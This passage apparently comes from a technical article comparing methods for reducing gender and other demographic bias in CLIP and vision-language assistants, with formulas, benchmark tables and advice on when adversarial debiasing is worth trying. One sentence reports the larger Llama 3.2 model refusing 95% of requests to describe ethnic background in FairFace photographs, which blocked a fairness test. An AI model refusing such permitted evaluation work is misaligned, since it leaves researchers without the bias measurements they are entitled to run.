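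The wording of a question can matter more than either. On CelebA, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had a gap of 1.8 points when asked whether the person was wavy-haired. When it was told to classify the hair as wavy or non-wavy and answer yes or no, the gap was 23.6 points, although overall accuracy rose from 66% to 75%. Tan and colleagues treat such cases as rare exceptions, but a developer who tests only one wording could easily miss one.

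Refusals can also prevent a test altogether. The larger Llama 3.2 model refused 95% of the time when asked to describe, in open-ended terms, the ethnic background of a person in FairFace photographs.

### How the simpler methods for CLIP work

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, introduced the projection method that appeared in several of the earlier comparisons. The user writes prompts that name the attribute, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and puts their embeddings into the columns of a matrix A. Multiplying any text embedding by

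$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

removes everything that lies in the space those prompts span.

This projection can remove more than gender. Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates, one for gender and one for everything else, and the two prompts are at (1, 1) and (−1, 1). They span the whole plane, so the projection would delete both coordinates. Their difference, (2, 0), lies only along the gender coordinate. Chuang and colleagues therefore add a calibration step that makes pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" similar after projection.

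One test measured accuracy at classifying hair colour in CelebA for the worst of four combinations of gender and hair colour. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, projection alone lowered this accuracy from 75.9% to 61.4%, but adding calibration raised it to 82.2%. With a larger model, ViT-L/14, projection with calibration raised it from 72.8% to 76.1%.

The closed-form method by Lian and colleagues, published in March 2026, avoids this problem by starting from the differences between prompts. A language model writes several versions of each query for each group, such as "a male doctor" and "a masculine doctor", and the method averages their embeddings. The formula shrinks the gender part of an embedding instead of deleting it. Shrinking makes the embedding less similar to the original, but the loss is only a fraction of what full deletion would cause, and that fraction equals the share of the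 gender part that the formula keeps. In the earlier two-coordinate example, both are 39%.

FairerCLIP, by Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, is the closest of these methods to an adversary. It learns one function for CLIP's image embeddings and another for its text embeddings, giving new embeddings $Z_I$ and $Z_T$. With Y for the task label and S for the protected attribute, training maximises

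$$D(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I D(Z_I,S)+D(Z_T,Y)-\tau_T D(Z_T,S)+\tau_z D(Z_I,Z_T)$$

Here D measures statistical dependence, including non-linear dependence, and the last term keeps images and texts aligned. The weights $\tau_I$ and $\tau_T$ play the same role as λ in adversarial training. A fixed formula computes the dependence, so there is no second network that could lag behind the first in training. Training alternates between the two functions, solving for one exactly while holding the other constant. Dehdashtian and colleagues report that this is 4 to 10 times faster than existing methods.

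FairerCLIP can also work without labels by using CLIP's own predictions. It updates the predicted task labels after each round but keeps its first attribute predictions, because debiasing gradually removes the information needed to predict the attribute.

DebiasLens, from *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, edits individual features inside an encoder. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of mostly zeros and then reconstructs the original from it. Single entries in this list often correspond to recognisable concepts. The method finds entries that are active for at least 90% of one group but less than 90% of every other group. It switches off the strongest of these, then mixes the reconstruction with the original embedding in a ratio of 60 to 40.

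A control experiment casts doubt on part of this explanation. In CLIP's image encoder, switching off the gender entries reduced gender skew from about 0.22 to 0.139, but switching off random entries reduced it almost as much, to 0.141. Nearly all of the reduction must therefore come from passing the embeddings through the autoencoder. Choosing the age and race entries instead of random ones made a clearer difference, lowering age skew from 0.958 to 0.832 and race skew from 0.610 to 0.558.

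### Results on shared tests

The DebiasLens experiments include a rerun of Berg and colleagues' adversarially trained tokens on the same CLIP model and FairFace photographs. The table gives gender MaxSkew@1000. Bend-VLM, another method without training, adjusts its correction to each query.

| | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.219 | 0.335 | 0.198 | 0.325 |
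| Adversarial tokens | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.193 | 0.287 |
| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 | 0.520 |
| Bend-VLM | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.091 |
| DebiasLens, text encoder | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.081 |

The tokens beat projection on three of the four kinds of query, and projection did worse than the original model on two. Bend-VLM and DebiasLens beat the tokens on all four. Chuang and colleagues' own results for projection also varied by model. Calibrated projection cut gender skew from 0.206 to 0.102 in a smaller version of CLIP, but only from 0.206 to 0.200 in ViT-L/14.

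The image-search test in which Lian and colleagues compared their formula with the tokens also included other methods.

| | Flickr30K recall@5 | Flickr30K MaxSkew@1000 | COCO recall@5 | COCO MaxSkew@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tokens | 87.2 | 0.129 | 77.2 | 0.128 |
| Calibrated projection | 85.3 | 0.143 | 75.2 | 0.138 |
| FairerCLIP | 87.9 | 0.122 | 76.8 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-clip | 87.7 | 0.117 | 76.1 | 0.099 |
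| Closed form | 90.4 | 0.118 | 81.1 | 0.101 |

Again the tokens did better than projection on every measure. But CLIP-clip, which only deletes coordinates, had less skew than the tokens and similar recall. The test somewhat disadvantaged the tokens, FairerCLIP and SFID, because they learned from cropped faces and were tested on everyday scenes. A developer with labelled photographs of everyday scenes might get better results from these three methods, but such photographs are hard to obtain, and the closed-form method doesn't need them.

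None of the methods made classification much fairer. When Lian and colleagues had ViT-L/14 recognise blond hair in CelebA, the average gap in true positive rates among four groups defined by gender and age was 25.1 points without debiasing. It fell to 24.0 with FairerCLIP and 23.6 with the closed-form method, and rose to 26.1 with calibrated projection. That last result conflicts with the improvement Chuang and colleagues found on the same task, although they used different groups and a different measure. Lian and colleagues didn't include an adversarial method, so their comparison doesn't show whether one would have done better.

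DebiasLens is the only one of the four alternatives that its inventors also tested on assistants. On InternVL2, it reduced the share of questions with significantly different answers for women and men by 40–50%, but it also lowered average general performance by 4 to 10 points.

### When an adversary is still worth trying

The methods differ a good deal in what they ask of a developer.

| Method | Labels | Training | Access needed |
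|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tokens | Protected attribute | About three hours on one GPU | Gradients through the text encoder |
| Adversary on the encoders | Protected attribute | Fine-tuning of the model | All weights |
| Data augmentation | No attribute labels | Ordinary training | All weights |
| Projection | None | None | Text embeddings |
| Closed form | None | None, but a language model writes prompts | Image and text embeddings |
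| FairerCLIP | Optional | Fitting two functions | Image and text embeddings |
| DebiasLens | Protected attribute, only to find the features | An autoencoder | An encoder's last layer |

The closed-form method is the better starting point for reducing gender bias in CLIP image search, because it requires little and does better than the adversarial tokens.

An adversary makes more sense when the attribute is hard to describe in words, because projection and the closed-form method both depend on prompts that describe it. Chuang and colleagues found that calibration without the initial projection worked for gender but did poorly on the Waterbirds backgrounds, and they suggest that gender is easier to describe. A speaker's accent, or the scanner that took an X-ray, may be even harder to describe. An adversary can instead learn from labels, which can exist for such attributes even when no good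 prompt does.

Adversarial debiasing is also a candidate when an organisation wants to release embeddings for tasks it can't foresee. Data augmentation isn't designed to hide an attribute, a direct penalty covers only one decision, and FairerCLIP needs a task label, even if only a predicted one. Linear projection can leave non-linear traces of the attribute. An adversary can target those traces without knowing the task, but attackers still recovered the attribute from many embeddings trained this way.

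For a single known decision with reliable labels, a penalty on the measured disparity is simpler to try first than an adversary. A developer who then adds an adversary should give it the same number of tuning runs as the penalty and ordinary training each received, and compare each group's accuracy as well as the disparity.
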